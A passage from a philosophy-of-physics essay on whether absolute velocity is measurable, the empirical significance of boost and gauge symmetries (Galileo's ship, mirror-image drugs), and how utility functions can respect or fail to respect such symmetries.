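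We can't show that absolute velocity is unmeasurable by pointing out that Galilean spacetime has none, because we prefer Galilean spacetime on the grounds that the standard of rest is surplus structure. If we could measure absolute velocity, we might well want to predict and explain its values, and then the standard of rest wouldn't be surplus. Roberts concludes that to determine what is measurable, we need both the laws and an account of what observers have access to.

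Luc (2023), in *The Unmeasurability of Absolute Velocities*, reconstructs Roberts's case against measuring absolute velocity as a proof by contradiction. Suppose the laws guarantee that an absolute speedometer in working order shows its own absolute speed. In one world, its speed is 10 m/s and the needle points to 10. A boost then adds 5 m/s to the velocity of everything in that world, in the device's direction of motion. The device is still in working order, and since its parts have the same relative positions as before, the needle still points to 10. But its speed is now 15 m/s, so the laws don't guarantee a correct reading.

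Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026) object in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe* that this argument begs the question. Newton's laws imply that boosts preserve relative quantities, given the unstated premise that forces depend only on such quantities. To conclude that absolute velocity is undetectable, we must also assume that every measurement result is recorded in a relative quantity, such as the position of a needle on a dial. A device's own absolute velocity is just as real in Newton's theory, so we need a reason to rule it out as the record.

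A collision shows what such a record might look like. If a ball hits a block of the same mass head-on and no kinetic energy is lost, they exchange velocities. If the ball starts at 10 m/s and the block is at rest, the block ends up moving at 10 m/s. With a boost of 5 m/s in the same direction, the ball starts at 15 m/s and the block at 5 m/s, and the block ends up at 15 m/s. The laws guarantee that the block's final absolute velocity equals the ball's initial absolute velocity in every boosted world.

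Roberts acknowledges the assumption about records and defends it with a story. In it, Sally can perceive her own absolute velocity and writes to tell Harry what it is. A boost changes her velocity but not the words on the page, so in the boosted world her letter is false. Sally can therefore perceive something she can't reliably put in a letter, and Roberts thinks people are not like that. Manero and colleagues reply that facts about human communication are facts about our world, which isn't Newtonian. They also imagine particles with two kinds of property, A and B, which never affect each other. No B-property could record an A-property, but it would be arbitrary to infer that only B-properties are detectable.

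Manero and colleagues claim only that Newton's laws by themselves don't rule out detecting absolute velocity, not that anyone could detect it, and they seem right. But a record stored in the block's absolute velocity would be useless. If Sally's brain contained such a record, it couldn't affect what she said, wrote or did, since all of these involve bodies moving relative to one another. Premise 2 follows if we add that an observation must be able to affect such things. This is a weak assumption about observers, but it isn't one of Newton's laws.

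### A speedometer on a road at rest

Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez (2022), in *Absolute velocities are measurable*, defend a different challenge, which they first published in 2020. Their "Basic World" has absolute space and obeys Newton's laws. It contains an endless straight road that is always at absolute rest and a car with an ordinary speedometer. When the car's absolute velocity is 30 m/s, the speedometer shows 30. They hold that a device measures a quantity if its reading is correct and would have changed to match if the quantity had been different.

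This requirement is weaker than Roberts's, which was that the laws must guarantee a correct reading whenever the device is properly set up. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez object that the laws allow the mercury in a well-made thermometer to fluctuate wildly, however unlikely that is, so by Roberts's standard no thermometer measures temperature.

The dispute then turns on which alternatives to the Basic World we should consider. All speeds here are in m/s:

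| World | Road | Car | Speedometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic World | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the car goes faster | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Everything is boosted | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Only the road moves | 5 | 30 | 25 |

Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez say that if the car's absolute velocity had been 40, the speedometer would have shown 40, because they think we should hold the road fixed. Similarly, when we ask what a thermometer would have shown if a patient had been a degree warmer, we don't imagine the whole universe a degree warmer. The car has also changed speed in the past without any change in the road.

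In *Absolute Velocities Are Unmeasurable*, Jacobs (2020) argues that this account of measurement is unreasonable and doesn't have the result Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez want. Jacobs considers the boosted world closer to the Basic World because the two look exactly alike, and in the boosted world the speedometer still shows 30. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez answer that overall similarity is a poor guide to what would have happened. They cite the philosopher Kit Fine's example that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war, even though a world in which the button failed would have been much more like ours.

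Jacobs also proposes that the speedometer must still read 30 in all nearby worlds where the car's absolute velocity is 30, and it doesn't if the road is moving at 5. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez doubt that a world with a moving road is nearby, since the road never moves in the Basic World. They suspect that whether someone counts it as nearby depends on whether that person already thinks absolute velocity is measurable.

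Luc thinks neither side has addressed whether anyone in the Basic World has a reason to trust the speedometer as a guide to absolute velocity. The reply in *Symmetries and Measurements* (Murgueitio Ramírez 2024) is that they might, just as intelligent people once had respectable reasons for thinking the Earth was at rest. But the inhabitants of the boosted world would have exactly the same evidence that their road was at rest, and they would be wrong. Luc points out that any hypothesis about absolute velocities that is reasonable in one world is equally reasonable in the other, and it is true in at most one.

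Part of the disagreement is about what it means to call absolute motion undetectable. Murgueitio Ramírez suggests that physicists usually mean that nobody can detect it from inside a closed system, such as a spaceship without windows. Philosophers have been arguing about whether anyone could measure it by any means, including by looking out at a road that happens to be at absolute rest. In *Observability, redundancy and modality for dynamical symmetry transformations*, Wallace (2019) holds that whether a quantity is observable depends on how the symmetry extends to other systems, especially measuring devices. On Luc's reading of Wallace, a speedometer measures the car's velocity relative to the road, which stays the same when both are boosted, so the speedometer gives no support to the idea that absolute velocity is measurable.

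The inference does not need a definition of measurement. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez agree with their critics that nobody could tell the Basic World from a boosted copy of it. We can replace premise 2 with this claim, and premise 3 with a rule against believing in differences between worlds that no observation could distinguish.

### Determinism as a test of redundancy

Earman agrees that we can't measure absolute velocity, but thinks the usual explanation is misleading. He says we can't measure it because Galilean spacetime has no standard of rest, and therefore no absolute velocity. Economy is a reason not to add such a standard. But once the symmetries of the laws and of spacetime match, Earman sees no further reason to treat histories related by a boost as redundant descriptions.

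Earman's test for redundancy is whether determinism would fail if we took the differences a transformation makes to be real. Determinism does fail if we take the electromagnetic potentials to be real, but boosts don't cause this problem. A boost can leave the two bodies on the spring in the same positions at time 0, but it changes their velocities then. The histories start differently, so they can continue differently without violating determinism. No Galilean transformation leaves a history unchanged up to time 0 and changes it afterwards.

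Conservation laws give Earman another reason to separate the two cases. Noether proved that symmetries involving arbitrary functions of time or place lead only to trivial conservation laws, while the symmetries of Galilean spacetime lead to informative ones, such as the conservation of momentum. It is hard to see how mere redundancy in a description could lead to informative laws. In the spring example, Newton's theory gives a total momentum that stays at 6 kg m/s throughout the original history, which is a substantive fact about the motion. But the Lagrangian built from differences in velocity allows arbitrary shifts a(t), and the total momentum it defines is zero whatever the bodies do.

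Earman also argues that invariants are too few to describe the world. In special relativity, the electric field E and the magnetic field B at a point depend on the observer's motion. In suitable units, all observers agree only about B² − E², B·E and functions of these. Both quantities are zero for every plane wave of light, whatever its brightness or color. Yet physicists can measure E from the force on a small charge at rest in the laboratory.

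A defender of the inference can reply that we measure the field relative to the laboratory, and that this relation is invariant. Earman regards this reply as a retreat that makes the principle unclear, because it readmits quantities that the principle was supposed to exclude. The reply doesn't raise this problem for velocity, though. No one doubted that a car has a velocity relative to the road, and being able to measure that velocity gives us no reason to believe that the car also has a velocity relative to space.

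In place of the inference, Earman recommends a longer procedure:

1. Find the symmetries that would make the theory indeterministic, and discard the differences they make.
2. Among the remaining variables, look for the smallest set with a well-posed initial value problem, so that initial data for those variables determine their later values.
3. Assume provisionally that these variables correspond to something real.
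4. Use the theory to explain how observers could measure them. If this fails, think again.

This resembles Gryb's test, and it seems to favour the inference Earman criticizes if we allow variables that combine the positions of several bodies. For the spring, the velocity of the centre of mass forms a set on its own because it never changes, staying at 1.2 m/s in the original history. But it fails at step 4 because nobody could measure it from inside. Reconsidering, we get Gryb's list, the distance and its rate of change, which are invariant under boosts.

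The best reply to Earman may be that determinism can't be the only test. Newton's theory is deterministic even with absolute rest, yet Earman rejects absolute rest on grounds of economy. Ismael's definition of superfluous structure covers both absolute rest and the potentials, since dynamical behaviour depends on neither. On this view, a symmetry of the laws is evidence that some structure is superfluous, but we still have to check whether it is. The oscillator map from the previous section fails this check, because the distance from the centre affects how the body accelerates.

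Earman also concedes that the result of the determinism test can depend on how we write a theory. Special relativity normally treats the metric as fixed. By adapting a method of the physicist Rafael Sorkin, we can treat the metric as a variable and add an equation that requires it to be flat. Any smooth map that moves the metric and the fields together then takes solutions to solutions, even if the map does nothing until after time 0. The test therefore classifies all these maps as redundancies, including the boosts that Earman wanted to exclude. If we insist on deriving the equations from a Lagrangian, we need an additional field, which may make this a physically different theory. Without that requirement, the change looks like a mathematical trick, and Earman worries that a substantive question should depend on what counts as a trick.

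### Deleting structure and identifying what remains

We can accept the argument against absolute rest and move to Galilean spacetime without also identifying whatever the automorphisms of Galilean spacetime relate to each other. Bradley and Weatherall (2025) explain in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* why that identification is a separate step, with different reasons and results.

One of their examples, from Dewar, is a theory about gloves. In the original theory, every glove is either left-handed or right-handed, and exchanging the two labels throughout preserves the theory. We can delete the labels and keep only the relation of matching. If there are three gloves and exactly two of them match, the original theory distinguishes two left gloves and a right one from two right gloves and a left one, but the new theory doesn't. Exchanging the two matching gloves is an automorphism of the remaining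 structure. They are still two gloves, since counting them as one would leave only two gloves in all instead of three.

A symmetry alone does not justify even deleting structure from a theory. Someone who thinks, as Kant did, that a single glove in an otherwise empty universe must still be left-handed or right-handed would want to keep the labels that distinguish the two. Bradley and Weatherall conclude that the case for deleting structure rests on both the symmetry and a view about which facts the theory should express.

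Deleting the standard of rest, ξᵃ, is like deleting the labels on the gloves. In Newtonian spacetime, the original spring history and the boosted one are not isomorphic, meaning that no map turns one into the other while preserving all the structure of spacetime. In Galilean spacetime, which lacks ξᵃ, the two histories are isomorphic because a boost is such a map.

It would be absurd to treat points of spacetime related by automorphisms as the same point. A shift in space combined with a shift in time can take any point to any other, so only one point would be left. A storm in Rome today and a storm in Paris next year would then happen at the same place and time. We need distinct points to represent distinct events, even if the points are all alike.

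Identifying points makes more sense in a phase space, where each point represents the state of a whole system. Physicists sometimes collapse each orbit of such a space to a single point, a procedure called symplectic reduction, because this can give a well-posed initial value problem. But Bradley and Weatherall argue that it doesn't remove surplus structure. In the gauge theories they discuss, the states on an orbit are already related by automorphisms, so there is no structural difference between them to remove. The procedure instead removes a choice among equally good ways of representing one situation, and they regard the reasons for doing so as pragmatic.

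The two spring histories are isomorphic in Galilean spacetime, so either can describe a given pair of bodies equally well. This doesn't show that they could never describe two different situations. Earman argues that isomorphic histories can attribute incompatible properties to the same point of spacetime. For example, Lucy can pick out a point as "here, now" and report that the electric field there is strong, while in a shifted history the field at that point may be zero. Those who want to treat the histories as the same can answer that a point has no identity apart from what happens at and around it. The point where the shifted Lucy stands would then be the same point as before, and her report would be true of it.

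The same disagreement arises over Leibniz's shifted worlds. Moving everything 5 m to the east preserves all the structure of Newtonian spacetime, including the standard of rest, so the original and shifted histories are isomorphic even with that standard in place. Deleting it makes boosted histories isomorphic to the originals too. To conclude that isomorphic histories are the same history, we need a further premise that the symmetries of the laws don't supply, such as Leibniz's principle that things that don't differ discernibly are identical, or the view that points have no identity of their own.

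## When does the same transformation make a real difference to a part of the world?

Even if we accept a premise of this kind and conclude that boosting the whole universe changes nothing, boosting a part of it can still change a great deal. In his *Dialogue* of 1632, Galileo told his readers to shut themselves below decks on a large ship with some butterflies, a bowl of fish and a bottle dripping into a vessel underneath. Steady motion makes no difference to what happens inside the cabin, as in Newton's Corollary V, but someone on deck can see where the ship is going.

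Say the ship lies 100 m from some rocks, and ignore the resistance of the water. Velocities are in m/s, with motion towards the rocks positive:

| What we boost | Ship | Rocks | Ship relative to rocks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ship stays 100 m away |
| The ship, by 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Ship hits the rocks after 20 s |
| Everything, by 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Ship stays 100 m away |
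| Everything except the ship, by −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | Ship hits the rocks after 20 s |

Until the collision, nobody in the cabin can tell any of these histories apart. The two histories with a collision differ only by a boost of everything, and so do the two in which the ship is safe. If boosts of everything are redundant, the table describes two situations, and a boost of the ship alone turns one into the other.

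### What it takes to observe a symmetry

Philosophers of physics say that a symmetry has direct empirical significance when we can observe it in the way Galileo described. In 2000, the philosopher Peter Kosso pointed out that this takes two observations. We have to observe that the transformation has taken place, and that something has nevertheless stayed the same. Brading and Brown (2004), in *Are Gauge Symmetry Transformations Observable?*, turned these into two conditions:

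- **Transformation Condition:** Transforming a part of the universe relative to some reference system produces a situation that we can tell apart from the original.
- **Symmetry Condition:** What happens inside the part gives us no way to tell the two situations apart.

We can tell from the shore that the ship's motion has changed, and from the butterflies that life in the cabin has not. The cabin has to be effectively isolated, so that its interactions with the outside are either too small to matter or irrelevant to the experiment. The two observations can come at different times. For example, we could finish the experiments in the cabin and discover only when the ship hits the rocks that it had been moving.

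A boost of the whole universe fails the Transformation Condition because nothing is left unboosted to serve as a reference. Brading and Brown argue that such a symmetry has only indirect significance, because it is connected to features of the laws, such as the conservation of momentum, that we can test on isolated systems. Galileo's ship is therefore evidence that the laws are symmetric under boosts, but not an example of a boosted universe.

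### Fitting a part to its surroundings

Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, worked out when transforming a part produces a new situation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Let s describe the part and e its environment, and write s∗e for the two together. Not every s fits every e. In a field theory, for example, the fields have to match at the boundary.
2. Take a symmetry σ of the whole. It transforms the part by σ_S and the environment by σ_E, so that σ(s∗e) = σ_S(s)∗σ_E(e). Greaves and Wallace assume that this describes the same possible world as s∗e, though they say that a sceptic can read "same" as "experimentally indistinguishable".
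3. Transform the part and leave the environment alone, which gives σ_S(s)∗e.
4. Check whether σ_S(s) still fits e and, if so, whether the combination describes a different world.

There are three possible results:

| Does the transformed part still fit? | Is there a new situation? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, whatever the states of the part and environment | No | Changing the electromagnetic potentials only well inside the part |
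| Yes, as long as the part is isolated | In general, yes | Boosting, turning or shifting a ship |
| No | Only if the environment also changes in a way that can be detected there | Charging a metal cage |

Boosting the ship changes only the relations between the ship and its environment, and nothing within either. Greaves and Wallace call such a case purely relational. Such cases need not involve motion. *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions* (2026) applies the same idea to superconductors. Each superconductor has a phase, an angle that no measurement on that superconductor alone can reveal. But if a thin barrier joins two of them, the current across it depends on the difference between their phases. Changing one phase by 90 degrees can start or stop a current, but has no effect if the other phase changes by the same amount.

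The metal cage is different because its surroundings have to change too. The physicist Michael Faraday lived inside a charged cube with lighted candles and electrometers, and could not detect the charge. The charge raises the electric potential by the same amount everywhere inside, which is a symmetry, but the raised potential would not match the surroundings unless someone changed them by putting charge on the outside of the cube. Greaves and Wallace put the uniform accelerations of Newton's Corollary VI in the same class, because something outside has to supply the gravitational field that accelerates everything equally.

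No part of the universe is perfectly isolated. Even a planet in the Andromeda galaxy pulls slightly on the ship, so a boosted ship never fits its old surroundings exactly. Greaves and Wallace therefore substitute a very similar state that does fit. They add that isolation depends on the instruments, since Galileo's passengers could have detected the ship's motion with a GPS tracker. Gryb is stricter, concluding that small interactions between the cabin and the shore undermine the case for treating boosts of the cabin as redundant, even if nobody notices their effects.

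### The dispute over local symmetries

Boosts are global symmetries, which act the same way everywhere. A local symmetry, such as a change to the electromagnetic potentials, can vary from place to place. Brading and Brown argue that local symmetries cannot have direct empirical significance. If we transform one region by a local symmetry and let the change fade out smoothly towards the next region, we have applied another local symmetry to the whole, so nothing has changed. Greaves and Wallace object that global symmetries are special cases of local ones, so it would be mysterious if a boost lost its significance when physicists moved to a theory with more symmetries.

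Both sides discuss an experiment described by the physicist Gerard 't Hooft. An apparatus splits a beam of electrons in two and recombines the halves at a screen, where they form an interference pattern. Putting a phase-shifter in the upper beam changes the pattern, although no measurement on the upper beam alone would reveal the shift. Greaves and Wallace compare the upper beam to the ship and the lower beam to the shore. Brading and Brown reply that a transformation that shifts only the upper beam must change abruptly somewhere between the beams, whereas a local symmetry must be smooth. Greaves and Wallace answer that only the states have to fit together, and that an abrupt change between the beams affects nothing because the electron wave is zero there.

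Friederich, in *Symmetry, empirical equivalence, and identity*, objects that the screen belongs to the environment and shows a different pattern, so the environment has changed too. Friederich also derives the traditional view from assumptions about parts and wholes. Any local transformation of a small region can be extended to a larger region so that it fades to nothing before the edge. The change can't be detected from outside the larger region, so the larger region is in the same physical state as before. If the state of the larger region determines the states of the regions within it, the small region is also in the same state as before.

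This argument doesn't apply to boosts in Newton's mechanics, because a boost cannot gradually decrease with distance from the ship. If the ship moved at 5 m/s, the water beside it at 4 m/s and water nearer the shore at 1 m/s, the distances between them would change.

Friederich argues in *Symmetries and the identity of physical states* that boosting the shore along with the ship would not cancel the effect of the boost, because ship and shore together are still only a part of the universe. Their relation to each other is the same as before, but they now move differently relative to the Sun. Friederich therefore counts the boosted ship as being in a different physical state, even though everything inside it is the same. Greaves and Wallace would say that only its relations have changed. Friederich accepts that there is more than one workable way to identify the states of a part, and whether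 the ship hits the rocks doesn't depend on which of these two is used.

A further criticism concerns cases like the metal cage. If the environment has to change too, the difference might be due entirely to the environment. Greaves and Wallace require a "principled connection" between the two changes, but don't say what it is. Murgueitio Ramírez and Teh, in *Abandoning Galileo’s Ship*, take it to mean that the charge on the boundary generates the symmetry, in the technical sense in which momentum generates shifts in position. They then examine a model with an electromagnetic potential A inside a region and a charged field φ on its boundary. Two transformations are important:

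- The local symmetry changes A to A − dλ and φ to φ − λ, where dλ is the rate at which λ varies from point to point.
- The boundary symmetry leaves A alone and changes φ to φ + α, where α is a constant.

The boundary charge generates only the boundary symmetry, so Murgueitio Ramírez and Teh conclude that the local symmetry lacks the significance Greaves and Wallace claimed for it. They admit that "principled connection" could mean something else.

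If λ has the constant value −α, both transformations leave A unchanged and add α to φ. But the local symmetry redescribes the whole system, while the boundary symmetry can change φ relative to a fixed standard outside the system. As with the ship, the same change in the numbers is a redescription if the standard of comparison changes too, and a real difference if the standard stays fixed. Murgueitio Ramírez and Teh therefore doubt that this kind of case really differs from that of Galileo's ship.

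Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, thinks Greaves and Wallace were right to ask whether states fit together, but should have asked this about physical states rather than their mathematical descriptions. Gomes fixes a convention for describing each part and then looks for physically different ways of joining the parts. The same ship and shore can be joined with any relative velocity, so boosts have direct significance. For local symmetries, Gomes finds such freedom only for transformations that are the same everywhere, and only in certain circumstances.

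All these authors accept that boosting the ship alone can make a real difference, because the internal states of the ship and the shore do not determine how the two are related. *Holism as the significance of gauge symmetries* (2019) gives the example of a ship that could be heading north-west at 10 km/h or south at 20 km/h, which are different states of the ship and sea together.

### The mirror image of a medicine

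Reflections are an example from outside mechanics. Ethambutol is an antibiotic for tuberculosis. Its molecule can't be rotated into its mirror image, just as a left glove can't be rotated into a right one. Chemists call the two forms (S,S) and (R,R). On their own, the two forms have the same distances between atoms and the same melting point. But the body's proteins are also handed, and can fit one form better than the other.

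According to *Stereoselectivity in Cell Uptake by SLC22 Organic Cation Transporters*, the two mirror-image forms of ethambutol differ in their effects and in their toxicity to the eyes, and doctors now use the pure (S,S) form. The (R,R) form does little against the bacteria. Replacing the drug with its mirror image can therefore endanger a patient's sight and leave the disease uncured.

The ethambutol that doctors prescribe can damage the optic nerve, as Sudhakar, Acharya and Kini (2025) explain in *Ethambutol optic neuropathy*, so calling one form a medicine and the other a poison is too simple. *Adverse Ocular Effects of Systemic Medications* gives the rate of this damage as 1% at daily doses of up to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and 50% at 60 to 100 mg per kilogram.

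If we reflect the patient along with the drug, including the bacteria in the patient's lungs, every protein fits the drug as before. The treatment therefore works equally well and carries the same risk, apart from minute effects of the weak interaction, which distinguishes left from right. The patient's heart is now on the other side, but the patient's own idea of left and right has been reflected too.

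Like the ship and the shore, the patient and the drug are still only part of the world. If the reflected patient ate an ordinary dinner, their digestive enzymes would fit only the mirror images of the proteins in the food. To keep everything working, we would have to reflect the food too, then the farm, and eventually everything else the patient depends on.

### Which boosts?

"Quotienting by boosts" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose we boost the ship by u and everything else by w. All such pairs (u, w) form a group, and the pairs in which u equals w form a smaller group within it. If the ship and the rocks start with velocities v₁ and v₂, their relative velocity becomes

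(v₁ + u) − (v₂ + w) = (v₁ − v₂) + (u − w).

Boosts with u = w leave the relative velocity unchanged. If we treat only these as redundant, a ship at rest relative to the rocks remains distinct from one approaching them at 5 m/s. If we allow u and w to differ, we can give the relative velocity any value. Quotienting by these boosts then treats the safe ship and the one heading for the rocks as the same, even though the difference may include everything the passengers care about.

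By Gryb's test, boosts of the ship become redundant again if we want to describe only the isolated cabin. But we cannot tell from this description whether the passengers will survive the next 20 seconds.

Gomes takes from Wallace the observation that in many theories, a model of an isolated part of the world can also serve as a model of a whole world, so the equations alone don't determine which domain we are dealing with. The two bodies on the spring, drifting at 10 m/s, could be a universe with nothing else in it, in which case boosting them may change nothing. They could also be a toy on the cabin floor, drifting towards the rocks with the ship. We have to say which we mean before we can decide whether the boost is redundant.

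## How does a utility function respect a group, and what if the group is too small?

Suppose that the boosts we mean are boosts of the whole universe. An agent's preferences can respect these boosts, or any other group, in two ways. Let x and y be histories and g a transformation in the group:

- **Indifference:** the agent ranks x and gx equally.
- **Order preservation:** the agent ranks gx against gy in the same way as x against y.

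Indifference implies order preservation. If x is as good as gx and y is as good as gy, an agent that prefers x to y must also prefer gx to gy. The converse is false. Suppose an agent on an endless flat plain wants to be as far east as possible, and g shifts every place 5 km east. The agent prefers a place at 7 km to one at 3 km, and after the shift it still prefers 12 km to 8 km. The shift preserves the order of every pair of places, but the agent isn't indifferent to it, since it prefers 8 km to 3 km.

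### Order preservation for gambles

Most real choices involve uncertainty, so order preservation should cover gambles too, which makes it a stricter requirement. To transform a gamble, we transform each outcome and keep the probabilities. Suppose the agent's utility is x³, where x is its distance east in km. It prefers an even chance of 0 or 10 km, with an expected utility of 500, to a certain 7 km, with a utility of 343. If we shift everything by 100 km, the gamble has an expected utility of 1,165,500 and the certain outcome has a utility of 1,225,043. The preference reverses, even though the shift preserves the order of certain outcomes.

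We can work out which utility functions pass this stricter test. Let u be the utility function, and define a new function that gives each history x the value u(gx). The expected value of the new function for a gamble is the expected utility of the transformed gamble. So if g preserves order, u and the new function rank all gambles alike. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. Hence

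u(gx) = a(g)u(x) + b(g), with a(g) > 0.

Indifference is the special case in which a(g) = 1 and b(g) = 0. If utility equals x, the distance east in km, a shift of 5 km east has a = 1 and b = 5. If utility is −2⁻ˣ, the same shift has a = 1/32 and b = 0.

This equation is a real constraint on preferences, even though u and au + b always represent the same preferences. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, distinguishes changing the numbers from changing the outcomes. Replacing u with au + b gives the same outcomes new numbers, as when we convert a temperature to Fahrenheit. Order preservation is about replacing the outcomes themselves, as when we heat the water.

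Goodsell shows how much this can add to standard decision theory. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of an outcome with utility −2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of −8, and so on. The sum for its expected utility is −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. Suppose that doubling the utility of every outcome preserves the order of gambles and that negating every utility reverses it. If the gamble is worth some utility w, then the same gamble with every utility multiplied by −2 is worth −2w. The original gamble gives a 1/2 chance of −2 and a 1/2 chance of this multiplied gamble, so w = ½(−2) + ½(−2w). Solving this gives Goodsell's value, w = −½.

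Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, uses the equation for u(gx) to find the possible forms of a utility function, extending a result about a single quantity in *Invariant Utility Functions and Certain Equivalent Transformations*. One of the cases fits boosts, since it involves adding the same amount to several quantities at once. Suppose that an agent's utility depends continuously on the velocities v₁, …, vₙ of n bodies on a line at a given moment. If boosts preserve order, U has one of two forms:

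- U = f(v₂ − v₁, …, vₙ − v₁) + Av₁
- U = exp(cv₁) × f(v₂ − v₁, …, vₙ − v₁) + E

Here A, c and E are constants, and f can be almost any continuous function of the relative velocities. With A = 0.1 in the first form, boosting the two bodies on the spring by 10 m/s raises the utility by 1, whatever their relative velocity. Indifference to boosts rules out even this dependence on absolute velocity, so the utility must be a function of the relative velocities alone.

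If a transformation preserves an agent's preference order and has finite order, the agent must be indifferent to it. A transformation has finite order if repeating it enough times restores the original, as two reflections or four quarter-turns do. If a quarter-turn g preserves preference order and an agent prefers gx to x, then it also prefers g²x to gx, g³x to g²x, and g⁴x to g³x. But g⁴x is x, so the agent would have to prefer x to itself. The equation gives the same result. If n repetitions restore every history and u is not constant, then aⁿ = 1. Since a is positive, a = 1, and then nb = 0, so b = 0. Reflections therefore can't preserve the preference order of an agent that prefers left gloves to right ones. Boosts other than the zero boost don't have finite order, because each repetition adds the same velocity again.

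### One history or two equally good ones

If x and gx are two descriptions of one history, any agent must be indifferent between them. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), call the corresponding principle invariance: different representations of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They consider it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it.

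People nevertheless violate it. In one study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and its aftermath, and that all 100 live through radiation. Others read the same figures as deaths, 10 with surgery and none with radiation. In the first group 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The wording affected experienced physicians just as much. Since the two versions give the same facts, a respondent whose choice depends on the wording has made a mistake.

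One remedy that Tversky and Kahneman discuss is to convert every description to a standard form before evaluating it. For boosts, the standard form could be the description in which the centre of mass is at rest. A utility function that takes this description as its input gives both spring histories the same value.

If x and gx are different histories, it is less clear that an agent has to be indifferent between them. The philosopher John Broome considered two principles that might apply (Mamou, 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). The first is that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is that outcomes may be different, but rationality requires indifference if nothing about the difference could justify a preference. Followers of David Hume reject both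 principles because they think any preference is rational if it is consistent with the agent's other preferences and does not rest on a false belief.

Broome worried that without some such principle, we could make any set of preferences consistent by splitting outcomes. For example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice can say that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, which would be cowardly. Mamou replies that standard decision theory takes a representation of the outcomes as given and doesn't assess whether it is the right one.

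So decision theory alone doesn't determine whether two boosted histories are one outcome or two. If they are one, caring about the difference is the same kind of mistake the patients make when they respond to wording. If they are two, an agent who is indifferent between them could come to care about absolute velocity without making that mistake. On Hume's view this would not be irrational, though it does have strange consequences.

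### An agent that wants absolute rest

Ana lives in Newtonian spacetime and wants her space probe to be at absolute rest. Her utility is −v², where v is the probe's absolute velocity in km/s after she uses its engine. All motion is along one line, and the engine can change the probe's velocity by any amount c without using fuel. The probe starts at rest relative to the Sun.

Boosts don't even preserve the order of Ana's preferences. She prefers a probe at rest to one moving at 5 km/s, but after a boost of −5 km/s the first probe is moving at −5 km/s and the second is at rest, so she prefers the second. A boost by w changes her utility from −v² to −v² − 2vw − w², which can't be written as a(−v²) + b because of the −2vw term. Her preferences respect shifts and reflections but not boosts, so the group they respect is smaller than the symmetry group of the laws.

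Ana doesn't know the probe's present absolute velocity V. Suppose that her probability distribution for V has mean m and standard deviation s. The expected utility of a change c is then

EU(c) = −E[(V + c)²] = −(m + c)² − s².

Her best choice is c = −m, which cancels the velocity she expects the probe to have. If m is wrong, we would normally expect evidence to correct it. But it never will, given two assumptions:

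1. Once we specify all the relative facts r, such as distances and relative velocities, V makes no difference to the probability of any evidence e that Ana could obtain: P(e | r, V) = P(e | r).
2. Before she looks at the evidence, Ana treats V as independent of the relative facts: P(r | V) = P(r).

The first assumption depends on Newton's laws and on the point about observers that came up earlier, that absolute velocity can't affect what they say or record in the positions of things. From the two assumptions together,

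P(e | V) = Σ P(e | r) P(r | V) = Σ P(e | r) P(r) = P(e),

where the sums run over the possible relative facts. By Bayes' rule, P(V | e) = P(V), so Ana's distribution for V is the same after any observation as before it.

The second assumption could be false. Someone who accepts Newton's hypothesis that the centre of the solar system is at rest will revise m whenever astronomers revise the Sun's velocity relative to that centre. But nothing can test the hypothesis itself, and m is no better supported than the hypothesis.

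Ben has the same utility function and evidence as Ana, but a different m. Ana's m is 0 because she thinks the Sun is probably at rest. Ben's is 370 km/s because he expects the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, to be at rest on average, and the Sun moves at about 370 km/s relative to it. Ana leaves the engine off, while Ben would slow the probe by 370 km/s. Ana estimates that Ben's choice would reduce expected utility by 370², or 136,900, and Ben estimates the same loss from hers. After a year, Ben's probe would be nearly 12 billion km from where Ana's would be, about 78 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Their disagreement about absolute velocity, which no one can detect, would therefore lead to a difference in the probe's position that a good telescope could detect.

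Other goals reduce the effect without removing it. If Ana and Ben also care about fuel, and their utility is −v² − c², the best choice is c = −m/2, so Ben slows the probe by 185 km/s.

They can't settle the matter by treating all velocities as equally likely either, because no probability distribution is spread evenly over an infinite range. If they use a finite range and assume that the Sun's absolute velocity is equally likely to be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000 km/s, then m = 0. If they assume the same about the absolute velocity of the microwave background, the range for the Sun is −630 to 1,370 km/s, and m = 370. Each assumption looks neutral, but the first favours Ana's choice and the second favours Ben's.

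Suppose instead that they want the probe to travel as fast as possible in the positive direction, so their utility is v. The expected utility of a change c is then m + c. Since m adds the same amount to every option, Ana and Ben rank the options the same way.

This works because boosts preserve the order of the new preferences. More generally, suppose that boosts preserve order and that an unknown boost is independent of everything else, including what the agent does. The boost then changes an option's expected utility from k to E[a]k + E[b], provided these averages are finite. Since E[a] is positive, the ranking of the options doesn't change. An agent can therefore care about absolute velocity without having to guess it when making choices.

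### What could replace absolute rest?

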